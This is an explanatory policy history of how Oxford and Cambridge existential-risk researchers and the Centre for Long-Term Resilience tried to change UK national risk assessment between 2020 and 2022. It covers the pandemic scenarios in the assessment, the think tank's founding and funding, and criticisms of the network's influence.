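# Existential-Risk Researchers and UK Government Planning for Extreme Risks, 2020–2022

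## How the UK assessed national risks before Covid-19

Between 2020 and 2022 a small group of researchers and policy advisers tried to persuade the UK government to plan for events that could kill much or all of humanity, such as pandemics deadlier than Covid-19 and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They came mainly from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and a new think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), published in June 2021, was their fullest statement and made 19 recommendations on biosecurity, AI, risk management and research.

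The government already had a system for ranking national dangers, and much of what the researchers wanted was to change it. The system centred on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that covered both threats, the official term for malicious risks such as terrorist attacks, and hazards, the term for non-malicious risks such as floods.

### Who ran the system

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) every two years. It was a unit of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the Cabinet. Until 2019 it kept two lists. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over the next five years. An earlier NSRA covered wider security risks, including those overseas, over 20 years. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) explained that merging the two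 let officials compare malicious with accidental risks, and domestic with foreign ones, for the first time.

The merged list contained about 130 risks, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords select committee that saw part of the classified text. Government departments looked for dangers in their own fields and wrote a scenario for each one. The Secretariat and groups of independent experts challenged each scenario and returned it to the department, which then filled in a template with the scores and the evidence for them. Departmental chief scientific advisers checked the templates. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers signed off the full assessment.

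Under the lead government department principle, the department that wrote a risk's entry usually had to prepare for the event as well. The Department of Health and Social Care was responsible for pandemics and the environment department for animal disease, and the secretary of state answered for the plans. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could advise and press departments, but the Lords committee found that it had no power to formally audit their preparations or interrogate their plans. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) quotes evidence from Katharine Hammond, the Secretariat's director from 2016 to 2020, who described it as principally a "co-ordinating" body. A sub-committee of ministers had overseen this work across government, but it last met in February 2017, and the government removed it from the list of committees in July 2019.

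Since 2008 the Secretariat had also published a public version, the National Risk Register. The edition in force in 2019, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), grouped many separate risks into broad categories, partly because the originals were sensitive, so each category's position was only an estimate. Local resilience forums, which bring together the police, councils, the NHS and other responders in an area, received the more detailed "Official-Sensitive" version. Outside researchers without clearance had the public register and whatever officials were willing to tell them.

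### The reasonable worst case and the grid

Officials could not plan for every version of every disaster, so they chose one version of each risk to plan for, called the reasonable worst-case scenario. The 2015 edition of the Cabinet Office's *National risk register of civil emergencies* defined it as "a challenging manifestation of the scenario after highly implausible scenarios are excluded". The Lords committee described it as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, used for planning rather than forecasting.

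The scenario then received two scores from one to five. Each step on the likelihood scale meant roughly a tenfold rise in probability. For hazards, officials used history and models where they had them. For instance, a 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of pandemic influenza at 3% in any year, or about 14% over five years, because there had been three such pandemics in the twentieth century. Malicious attacks had no comparable record, so analysts weighed the attackers' willingness and capability against the vulnerability of their targets.

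To be included in the 2017 edition, a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of striking the UK within five years. It also had to be a civil emergency, meaning an event with serious consequences for people, places or security in the UK. The grid therefore included floods, which climate change made more likely, but not climate change itself. The time window seems to have shortened further after the merger. The Lords committee gave it as two years, based on correspondence with the Cabinet Office.

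The impact scale also rose in tenfold steps. In 2019 the assessors scored harm under seven headings: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, security, international order, the environment and the economy. They combined the scores into a single figure, then plotted each scenario's impact against its likelihood on a grid.

The two entries for human epidemics show how much the assessment depended on the choice of scenario. For an "influenza-type pandemic", the health department assumed a pandemic like that of 1918, with half the population falling ill. For an "emerging infectious disease", it assumed an outbreak on the scale of SARS in 2002–2003, or of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in South Korea in 2015.

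| | Influenza-type pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2017 public register | 20,000 to 750,000 | up to 100 |
| People ill, 2019 assessment | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Deaths, 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 200 |
| Overall impact score, 2019 (out of 5) | 5 | 3 |
| Points across the seven headings, 2019 (out of 245) | 113 | 40 |

The deaths differ by a factor of about 4,000, but the overall scores differ by only two steps, which would mean a factor of 100 if each step were a tenfold increase. The overall score also includes harms other than deaths, and even the small outbreak scored four out of five for economic harm. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, like the diseases in the right-hand column, but it spread on the scale shown in the left-hand column.

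The officials who built the grid warned readers in 2019 not to let a risk's position or colour dictate strategy. Malicious risks tended to be placed towards the likelier side because of how intelligence analysts assess them, and confidence in those scores was lower. A single scenario could also understate the combined risk. For example, an outbreak of foot and mouth disease might be unlikely in a given period, while the chance of some exotic animal disease was much higher. In the influenza entry, the officials added that pandemics "significantly more serious" than their scenario were possible, but influenza already scored five, the highest score on the scale, so a worse pandemic could not be scored higher.

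Planners used the NSRA's planning assumptions more than its grid. For each kind of consequence, such as mass casualties or loss of power, officials took the most severe figure from any scenario. In their hypothetical example, a terrorist attack causes 400 casualties, an industrial accident 200 and a flood 1,000, so hospitals should plan for 1,000 whatever the cause. A capability built this way should also be of some use in a disaster nobody listed, but the maximum officials plan for depends on which scenarios they include.

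Some people around the system had long been uneasy about relying on one scenario per risk. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that readers would take the single scenario for a prediction. The Covid-19 Inquiry agreed with her and wanted several scenarios for each risk, including some beyond the reasonable worst case. Hammond answered that no system can plan for everything and that the Secretariat did not have the staff to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. That seems a fair account of its resources, but it is a weaker defence of a choice that left non-influenza pandemics with no scenario above 200 deaths. The researchers pressed their own criticisms once Covid-19 had arrived.

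### Extreme, global catastrophic and existential risk

The researchers were interested in events larger than anything on the grid. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to the Lords committee on behalf of CSER, described a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause very large loss of life or value across the whole world. The field has no settled threshold for such a catastrophe, though the Black Death would qualify. Key works refer to the death of 10% or more of humanity, and some set the threshold as low as ten million deaths.

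An existential risk goes further, threatening human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. By definition, humanity has never been through an existential catastrophe, so there is no record from which to estimate its frequency, and any response has to come before the event. *Future Proof* and CSER's evidence use *extreme risk* to cover both global catastrophic and existential risks.

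In the government's worst influenza scenario, 820,000 people would die, about 1.25% of the UK population. The same death rate worldwide would kill nearly 100 million people, well above the lower threshold for a global catastrophe but only an eighth of the higher one.

The Lords committee used "extreme risk" more loosely. Its members found no single accepted definition, so they wrote their own: a high-impact event that does widespread damage to society and to the government's strategic aims, whether globally, nationally or regionally. A severe solar storm over Britain fits that definition. An official promise to prepare for "extreme risks" may therefore not refer to the risks the researchers had in mind.

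The best-known estimate in the field comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and the first-named author of *Future Proof*. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six. This is a personal judgement based on the arguments and evidence for each danger, and other informed people arrive at very different numbers.

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century would be roughly 1 in 110 for any five years if the risk were spread evenly, which he did not claim. That is far above the register's floor of 1 in 20,000, so probability alone would not have kept such a risk off the list. The obstacle was the kind of evidence officials would accept. They included only events they had grounds to think could plausibly happen within five years, and much of Ord's concern was with technologies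 that did not yet exist.

### The two research centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Its staff studied humanity's long-run prospects and the technologies that might end them, chiefly AI and engineered pathogens. CSER quoted Bostrom's definition of existential risk to the Lords. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at the institute and a co-author of *Future Proof*, gave oral evidence to the same committee on how quickly the technologies for engineering a biological weapon were advancing.

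The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. It draws on several disciplines to study risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and it has paid more attention than most to how a disaster unfolds. Avin and colleagues proposed that analysts ask which critical system a danger would break, how the damage would spread worldwide, and why people would fail to stop it. For a disease, the answers might be the human body, air travel and slow detection. The NSRA instead began with a list of hazards and assigned each one to a department. CSER staff also knew the official system more closely than most academics, because they had held detailed discussions with the departments that did risk assessment and foresight.

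### Adoption and credit

A proposal from the researchers counts as adopted if an official document commits the government to its substance, partly adopted if officials took up one piece of it or a weaker version, and not adopted if they rejected it or left it out. These grades may overstate what the government did, because a department can make a commitment and then do little. They may also understate it, because most of the NSRA is secret and a change to it may never have appeared in a public document.

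Crediting the researchers requires different evidence: an official document that cites them, testimony from officials who handled the decision, or at least a sequence of dates that fits. Dates are the weakest of these. If the government committed before the researchers first proposed the idea, the claim fails, but a later commitment makes it only possible. The relevant date is when they first put the idea to officials, in private or in print, which may be well before June 2021.

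A resemblance between the researchers' proposals and later government documents is not enough to show influence, because other people were asking for the same things. In January 2021, for example, the Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the NSRA, which no outside body had reviewed before. In March the government used the Integrated Review, its statement of security and foreign policy, to promise a review of the NSRA's methodology. *Future Proof* appeared in June. In September the Academy advised officials to use a range of scenarios for each risk and to stop letting likelihood drive their priorities. If a later NSRA resembles what the researchers wanted, the resemblance might come from them, from the Academy, from Hine's complaint a decade earlier, or from the pandemic, which was leading officials across Whitehall to similar conclusions.

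Researchers can also influence officials without leaving a record, since officials seldom cite conversations. Without a citation or testimony, such influence is unproven, but it may still have occurred. Praise from Parliament also needs careful interpretation. Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, was a member of the Lords committee, so its agreement with the researchers is not fully independent support. Select committee recommendations also do not bind departments.

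## The founding of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2019–2021

In November 2019, Angus Mercer, a former civil servant, became the sole director of a new company, Alpenglow Group Limited. It aimed to bring university research on extreme risks into Whitehall. The company became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that published *Future Proof*.

### From Alpenglow to CLTR

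Alpenglow Group Limited was incorporated on 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial copy of the register data. The official register entry, Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, gives the same date for Mercer's appointment. Alpenglow was a company limited by guarantee, a form many British non-profits use because it has no shareholders.

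Alpenglow took the name Centre for Long-Term Resilience no later than May 2021, just before *Future Proof* was published. The EA Forum had an entry under the new name by 31 May, and an editor added "previously known as Alpenglow" on 3 June. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom consider existential risk a high priority. The company kept its old legal name, so funders were still listing grants to Alpenglow in 2022.

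Early versions of that entry listed AI, biosecurity and climate change as CLTR's subjects. Later versions dropped climate change, and CLTR's *About* now lists nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts as outside its current focus. AI and biosecurity were the subjects that had worried Ord most in *The Precipice*, where he estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century and a one in thirty chance that engineered pandemics would.

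Mercer had worked in law, public affairs and government. According to CSER, he had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he had also been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the secretary of state's office. Before that he was a senior manager at a London public affairs consultancy, with clients such as the Gates Foundation. His co-founder, Sophie Dannreuther, had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which ran the NSRA. CSER also says she co-founded HIPE, a network that helped civil servants increase the impact of their careers. She joined the board in December 2020 and led CLTR's dealings with academics.

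*Future Proof* came out while these two were still CLTR's only staff. Six months later, CLTR announced its first two hires and planned to grow to six people by the summer of 2022. Longterm Wiki's copy of the announcement, *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, is dated 17 December 2021. Jess Whittlestone, who became head of AI policy in March 2022, came from CSER and its Cambridge neighbour, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Gabriella Overödder, who took over operations, had run Effective Altruism Sweden.

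### The same people on both sides

CLTR called itself a link between academics and policymakers, and academics also helped to run it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, joined the board in February 2020 while working at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism. Two FHI researchers, Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson, followed on 6 March, five days before the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. Of the five people on the board by the end of 2020, all but Bowerman later co-wrote *Future Proof*.

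Six of the report's eleven authors had worked at FHI: Ord, Leung, Nelson, Markus Anderljung, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett. Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield were at CSER, and Mercer and Dannreuther ran CLTR. The eleventh, Sam Hilton, had worked for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in long-term policy. Officials who heard similar advice from FHI, CSER, CLTR and the parliamentary group were often hearing it from the same circle of people, and should have treated it as closer to one opinion than four.

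Leung left FHI for the AI company OpenAI in 2021 but stayed on CLTR's board until 8 December 2022, according to Companies House. While she held both roles, CLTR was advising the government on how to regulate AI. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI influenced the advice, and Leung was one of five directors, but this was a conflict of interest that a careful official would have wanted to know about.

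### Turning research into requests

CLTR says it was founded because ministers and officials spend their time on whatever is urgent and seldom reach problems that are important but distant. An academic paper does little to change this, because it may show that engineered pathogens are dangerous but will rarely name the department that should act, the first thing it should do, or the sum it should ask the Treasury for. CLTR tried to supply these details. It offered government "extra hands" and described its proposals as small, cheap changes that would work like an insurance policy. *Future Proof* turned the researchers' concerns into specific requests with estimated costs.

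In the last four months of 2022 CLTR responded to the Office for AI's paper on regulation, gave evidence to two Commons committees and published a reply to the government's Resilience Framework two days after it came out. Its private work, according to CLTR (2025), included workshops, help in placing experts inside government, and red-teaming of policy decisions, which means looking for weaknesses in a plan before it goes ahead. This work may have mattered more than the consultation responses, but it leaves few documents, so published sources mostly miss it.

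This kind of access depended on people officials already knew. Mercer and Dannreuther had been colleagues of the civil servants they were trying to persuade. Whittlestone had advised the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on data and AI, before she joined. Ord's own biography lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies he has advised. This is good evidence that people at the centre of government heard his views, but the biography gives no dates or subjects, so it shows little about what came of his advice.

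Ord's most visible moment came on 22 September 2021, when Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted him by name in a speech to the UN General Assembly, according to the government's published text. Johnson compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and borrowed Ord's line that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble. But Johnson did not adopt Ord's ranking of risks. The speech called for action on climate change before the COP26 summit in Glasgow, and Ord had put the chance of climate change causing an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

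### Who paid

Most of CLTR's known early money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a self-described "virtual fund" that assesses applications and advises donors on where to give. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million, which also came from Tallinn through another charity.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists three recommended grants to Alpenglow: $1,013,000 in the first half of 2021, $885,000 in the second half and $908,000 in the first half of 2022. The total of $2,806,000 matches the "over $2.8 million" by June 2022 reported in the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Tallinn was the donor each time, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central charity in the movement, was to receive the money on Alpenglow's behalf. The list does not confirm that the grants were paid. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations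 Announcement* (2021) warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons, though there is no sign that Alpenglow's did.

Alpenglow was due to receive one of the largest grants in each round, and in the 2022 round only Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, was due to receive more. Critics of the field care about who makes these decisions. "Recommenders" (six in the second half of 2021, five in early 2022) each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. The donor decided how much to trust each recommender, and software combined the answers. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) explained, the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everybody finds acceptable. This is a reasonable way to find unusual projects, but it also means that a think tank advising the British government could get a million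 dollars because very few people were enthusiastic about it.

The same donor supported CLTR's closest allies. In the first half of 2021, the period in which *Future Proof* appeared, the fund recommended these grants from Tallinn:

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Alpenglow (CLTR) | $1,013,000 |
| FHI: its Centre for the Governance of AI, and a support programme run by a Californian charity | $731,000 |
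| CSER: direct support, and a similar programme | $182,000 |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | $171,000 |
| Total | $2,097,000 |

Another early source was the EA Infrastructure Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations from the movement's supporters. The fund's grant was $100,000, according to the EA Forum's entry, which cites the fund's May 2021 report. Later that year the fund was due to receive $699,000 from Tallinn, so the two sources were not wholly separate. The entry also cites CLTR's annual report for 2022 for gifts of $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, which works on dangers from AI and synthetic biology, and over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation.

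The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to Alpenglow in 2019 or 2020, so Tallinn probably did not fund CLTR through it during the centre's first year, when officials were preparing the Integrated Review.

Outside assessments of CLTR are scarce. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended it to donors in August 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* reproduces part of the review, which credits CLTR with many recommendations that the Ministry of Defence adopted in its AI strategy, and with others in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The links supporting both claims lead to CLTR's own website. Founders Pledge has also been the receiving charity for several of CLTR's later grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This administrative role need not bias the review, but Founders Pledge is sympathetic to CLTR and is repeating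 CLTR's account of its success, so the review should carry about as much weight as that account.

### Whose risks, whose values

In December 2021, six months after *Future Proof*, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, which criticised scholarship in their own field rather than CLTR. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk and combined three beliefs: that humanity should use technology to exceed its present biological limits, that the best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do now.

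Few people hold all three views, and the choice between them affects what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived in peace for a million years but never developed advanced technology, an outcome many people would call a success. Cremer and Kemp thought that a small, unrepresentative group should not settle such questions for everyone, especially while its advice was reaching governments. They asked for more varied funding, a clear separation between the study of how catastrophes happen and the ethics of why they matter, and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

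Cremer also wrote that colleagues had urged her and her co-author not to publish, some because they feared that funders would react badly. This is her account, and the funders may never have intended to do so. But both authors worked at centres funded by the same donor, and a researcher in that position might well keep quiet without being asked.

Journalists took up the subject later, after the government had made AI safety a priority. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, published by Politico in September 2023, described the influence that people with ties to effective altruism had over the prime minister's AI policy. Critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that it served the interests of the large AI companies. A month later Brendan Bordelon reported for the same outlet that money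 linked to the movement was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices in Washington. CLTR has also helped to place experts in government, which raises the question of who paid their salaries, but the American case cannot answer that for Britain. Both articles describe 2023, so they are evidence of how far the network had spread by then, but only weak evidence that it influenced any decision in 2021.

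The complaint about companies has some force because Tallinn was paying for advice on how to govern AI companies while he had money in them. He was an early backer of DeepMind, and in May 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, another AI developer. But he has also spent years warning that AI could kill everyone, and CLTR was asking for more oversight of the industry, which seems unlikely to serve an investor's interests.

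One reply is that the policies can be justified without longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley accepted that a democratic government could not act on the strongest form of longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. British officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in their planning scenario at 820,000. If one pandemic in ten were that bad, the average toll would be about 2,500 deaths a year, which is reason to spend some money on prevention whatever one thinks about the far future.

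This works well for pandemics but much less well for AI. There is no series of past AI disasters from which to calculate a frequency, so the benefit of any precaution depends on somebody's estimate. In 2021 the best-known estimates came from the group that was asking for the precautions. An official who accepted Ord's estimate of one in ten was relying on the group's judgement, even if she rejected its ethics. Some scientists outside the group shared its concern. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

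In its defence, CLTR says that it is independent and non-partisan, and that effective altruism is one of several influences, alongside private-sector risk management, civil service reform and concern for the victims of disasters. It also says that it tries to reflect the values of "everyone working in the field". Reflecting those values would not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection, which was that the people working in the field were unlike the public.

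The evidence supports the charge of narrowness. CLTR was tiny, its board and authors came largely from two university centres and one social movement, and a single donor supplied most of the money it is known to have received by mid-2022. The charge of secrecy is much weaker, because the main funder published its grants and the unnamed foundation is the only real gap in disclosure. CLTR also did not covertly bring a techno-utopian programme into government, since a government could want better pandemic planning or a senior official in charge of risk without holding any of the three beliefs that Cremer and Kemp described. Private groups with narrow funding often lobby ministers, who are free to refuse them. This case was unusual because officials had few other experts on the subject to consult, so they had little means of telling whether the advice reflected a consensus or the views of a small,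 connected group.

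## What the researchers said Covid-19 had revealed, 2020

In July 2020 Sam Hilton, Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield, who later co-wrote *Future Proof*, sent the Commons Science and Technology Committee written evidence criticising the risk system. They wrote as researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Humanity Institute. The committee had asked how ready the UK was for future outbreaks and had named the National Risk Register as something to consider. In November Hilton and Caroline Baylon, both CSER research affiliates, published an expanded version as CSER's *Risk management in the UK* (2020).

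Both documents argue that officials underestimated pandemics other than influenza because of the way they chose, scored and acted on risks, and that they were probably missing other dangers for the same reason. In July, the Commons evidence described the assessment process as not "fit for purpose". Hilton and Baylon were milder in November, describing its shortcomings as opportunities for improvement and praising British risk management by international standards, though they still thought major risks might be going unidentified.

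### How they worked

The researchers talked to current and former civil servants, government scientists and academics who had worked with them, and read the published policy papers. Hilton had worked on nuclear safety and financial stability as a civil servant. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which he sent to the Lords committee in February 2021, he reported twelve civil service interviews, most of them before Covid-19.

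That timing is useful because the officials described the system before anyone knew which of its entries would prove badly wrong. They said that it was hard to raise novel risks, that ministers cared most about what might happen while they were in office, and that decision-makers did not engage unless analysts could point to something concrete on its way.

Twelve conversations can show that these problems existed, but not how common they were across departments. The Commons evidence cites an appendix of interview notes that Parliament's published version omits, so outsiders cannot check most of the claims against what people said. Hilton also reported that the officials he spoke to thought the 2017 estimate for emerging diseases was justifiable on the evidence of the time, so his interviewees supported his description of the process more than his judgement of it.

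The larger weakness is that the researchers chose their case in hindsight. They studied pandemics in depth because pandemic planning had just failed, but pandemics were two entries in a list of about 130. To learn whether the system was generally poor, they would have needed to examine other entries too, including some that officials got roughly right. In their evidence to the Commons, they nevertheless called the error "an inevitable feature of a flawed system", which one case cannot establish.

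They also compared the government with large firms and with other countries. Large firms had overhauled their risk management after the 2008 financial crisis, and the researchers wanted to borrow their methods, though they admitted it was unclear whether every method would work for a whole nation. The international comparison was weaker. It relied partly on the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which had ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, and the events of 2020 had made that ranking look like a poor guide. The researchers noted that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had 94 staff, while its Swiss equivalent had 330, South Korea's 435 and Norway's 670, but these agencies do different jobs. The Secretariat's new director, Roger Hargreaves, told the Lords committee that November that it had about 150 core staff (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020).

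Hilton was working for Lord Rees on the campaign to set up that committee when he and Baylon wrote their paper. Rees then sat on the committee, as did Lord Browne, who was a visiting researcher at CSER.

### Where "up to 100 fatalities" came from

The Commons evidence was meant to explain how officials reached the 2017 Register's figure of up to 100 deaths from an emerging infectious disease. By February 2021 Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people in the UK.

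From old editions of the Register, the researchers guessed that officials had based the figure on SARS in 2002 and Ebola in 2013. Classified papers released later confirm the part about SARS. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert panel serving the health department, advised that another outbreak like SARS was likely. For the 2014 classified assessment, officials assumed 2,000 cases and a death rate of up to 10%, based on global experience of SARS, which gives the 200 deaths in the entry released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The public Register of 2015, quoted at the time by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2015), gave about 2,000 infections and some 100 deaths, so the figure was in print two years before the edition that made it notorious.

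Officials underestimated how far the disease would spread, though not how deadly it would be, since Covid-19 killed a much smaller share of those it infected than SARS did. They expected a cluster of similar cases to alert hospitals, whose infection control would then contain it. In the same text, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they acknowledged that an emerging airborne disease could spread steadily from person to person, but they gave no scenario or figures for this.

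For influenza, by contrast, they left out the effect of any countermeasures, on the grounds that nobody could predict how well these would work against an unknown strain. The same grid therefore included one estimate of the harm after a successful response and another of the harm with no response at all. Hilton, Ord and Belfield, who had not seen this example, had recommended drawing up two worst cases for each risk, as they said well-run firms do. The one before mitigation is for comparing risks with each other, and the one after it shows executives how much damage they are still accepting. The classified papers are better evidence for this proposal than anything the researchers could cite in 2020.

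The researchers' case was weaker when they said that officials had ignored academic research and failed to consult the relevant academics. Some published work did contradict the estimate. A World Economic Forum report of 2016 and a Global Challenges Foundation report of 2017 both described a SARS-like disease killing tens of millions. The Commons evidence cited a third source, FHI's own 2008 survey, as showing an academic consensus about existential threats, though Hilton later claimed only "some degree of academic consensus". But the health department had consulted experts and based the scenario on their advice. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Advisory Committee had added that it could not suggest an estimate of likelihood or impact for anything beyond a SARS-like event, but officials kept the scenario without the caveat.

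An official guide to the NSRA's method, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), suggests another cause. The Secretariat tried to avoid listing several scenarios with very similar consequences, and could leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. A coronavirus pandemic might well have seemed to duplicate pandemic influenza. No document shows officials rejecting one for that reason, but they assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics.

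The researchers proposed sorting diseases into three groups by how they behave. The first would hold diseases that cannot be contained but kill a fairly small share of those infected, as in 1918, and officials would have to accept that such a disease need not be influenza. The second would hold containable diseases with a high death rate, such as SARS and Ebola. The third would hold diseases that spread uncontrolled and have a high death rate, such as the Black Death. As far as the researchers knew, nobody in government had prepared for a disease of this third kind. Covid-19 fits the first group, regardless of its virus family.

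### A two-year horizon and a floor on likelihood

In 2019 officials shortened the assessment's horizon from five years to two. The researchers objected that this hides slowly growing dangers, such as risks from new technology. For example, a hypothetical hazard with no chance of striking in the first two years and a 2% chance in each of the next eight would have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of striking at least once in ten years, but a two-year assessment would put its risk at zero.

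Hargreaves gave the Lords several reasons for the change. He said that analysts can describe a risk more precisely over a short period, and that planners need precision. Departments also received information about longer trends alongside the scores, and two years or less was enough to greatly improve readiness for most emergencies. Since officials redo the assessment every two years, they would add the hazard from the illustration to the next edition, just as it became possible.

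Whether that is soon enough depends on how long preparation takes. If it takes five years, a government that waits for the next edition has about a 10% chance of being hit before it is ready, compared with 6% if it starts at once. The delay matters for flood defences or vaccine factories, but hardly for a plan or a training exercise. Lord Rees made a similar point to Hargreaves, saying that protective clothing can be stored for ten years and is worth buying even if the chance of needing it in any year is under 5%. Hargreaves agreed that thinking longer term helps and said that departments were free to do so.

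The floor on likelihood excluded natural disasters and accidents with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For example, a disaster with a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of killing 20 million people causes 100 expected deaths a year. An accident with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing 1,000 causes the same number, but officials would assess only the accident.

Expected deaths are not the only sensible basis for planning, and Hargreaves argued that officials could not usefully plan for some very rare events. He put a large meteor strike at the limit of what they could plan for. He said the NSRA was not a scriptwriting meeting for a disaster film, and that academics were better placed to think about the most extreme cases. Hilton, one of the researchers, had a good answer to part of this, which was that some rare disasters would be cheap to prepare for. A volcanic eruption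 large enough to stop the world's food production might come once in 100,000 years, and a government could prepare by storing mushroom spores and bacteria that grow on wood, to feed people until harvests returned. That proposal is speculative, but officials cannot find out whether it is worth the money if they never assess the risk.

He also argued that the floor forces assessors to discard risks based on guesses. If experts think the yearly chance of an event lies anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, its inclusion in the NSRA depends on which guess the assessors use. This seems to be the best objection to the floor, and it applies most strongly to the dangers that FHI and CSER studied.

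The researchers were also wrong to call the floor inconsistent with nuclear safety rules, under which a power station should expose any one member of the public to less than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death. An event below the NSRA's floor cannot expose anyone to more than that, even if it would kill the entire population. The case against the floor has to be that twenty million deaths at once are worse than one would judge from the risk to each individual.

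Neither the Register's time horizon nor its likelihood floor accounts for the mistake over Covid-19, although the Commons evidence gave the disease as an example of a risk that these rules caused officials to neglect. The Cabinet Office said the 2017 Register covered the next five years, so Covid-19 fell within its horizon. Emerging diseases were also well above the floor. Officials rated them four out of five for likelihood, level with pandemic influenza, according to the Institute of Strategic Risk Management's *white paper on risk assessment and risk planning*, and one classified edition released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) rated the overall risk "High". The objections to the two rules may well be sound, but they rest on reasoning about other risks, and the pandemic is not evidence for them.

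### Recent events and trimmed worst cases

The researchers' complaint that officials looked mainly at the recent past has better support. Hilton gave the example of volcanic ash, which entered the classified assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although geologists already knew of a far larger eruption in 1783. Disinformation entered the public Register in 2020, after false claims had led people to attack 5G phone masts. For emerging diseases, officials considered SARS but not the plague or the cholera pandemics of the nineteenth century, although they went back to 1918 for the influenza entry.

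Even a longer historical record would not be enough for the largest risks. The Commons evidence referred to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that the record contains too few of the worst catastrophes because people can only look back on a past their ancestors survived. Hilton and his colleagues wanted officials to supplement history with red-teaming, tabletop exercises and wider consultation. Hargreaves said that the Secretariat already combined historical data with trends, horizon scanning and academic advice to avoid preparing only for past crises. The volcanic ash and disinformation entries suggest that the Secretariat did not always succeed.

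Dame Deirdre Hine had worried that readers would mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. The researchers went further, arguing that officials had shaped the scenarios to fit what government could cope with. They relied mainly on evidence from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who had told a Commons committee in 2011 that the true worst case for influenza was bird flu becoming transmissible between people and killing 60% of those infected. Planners thought this "almost unpreparable for" and instead chose the 1918 pandemic as something the NHS could reasonably plan for at a reasonable cost.

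Trimming the scenarios in this way is defensible for planning, since a hospital gains little from being told to prepare for the end of the health service. But officials also used the scenarios to compare the size of different risks, and the trimming made that comparison misleading. A minister looking at the grid could not tell that the NHS's budget had partly determined influenza's position on it.

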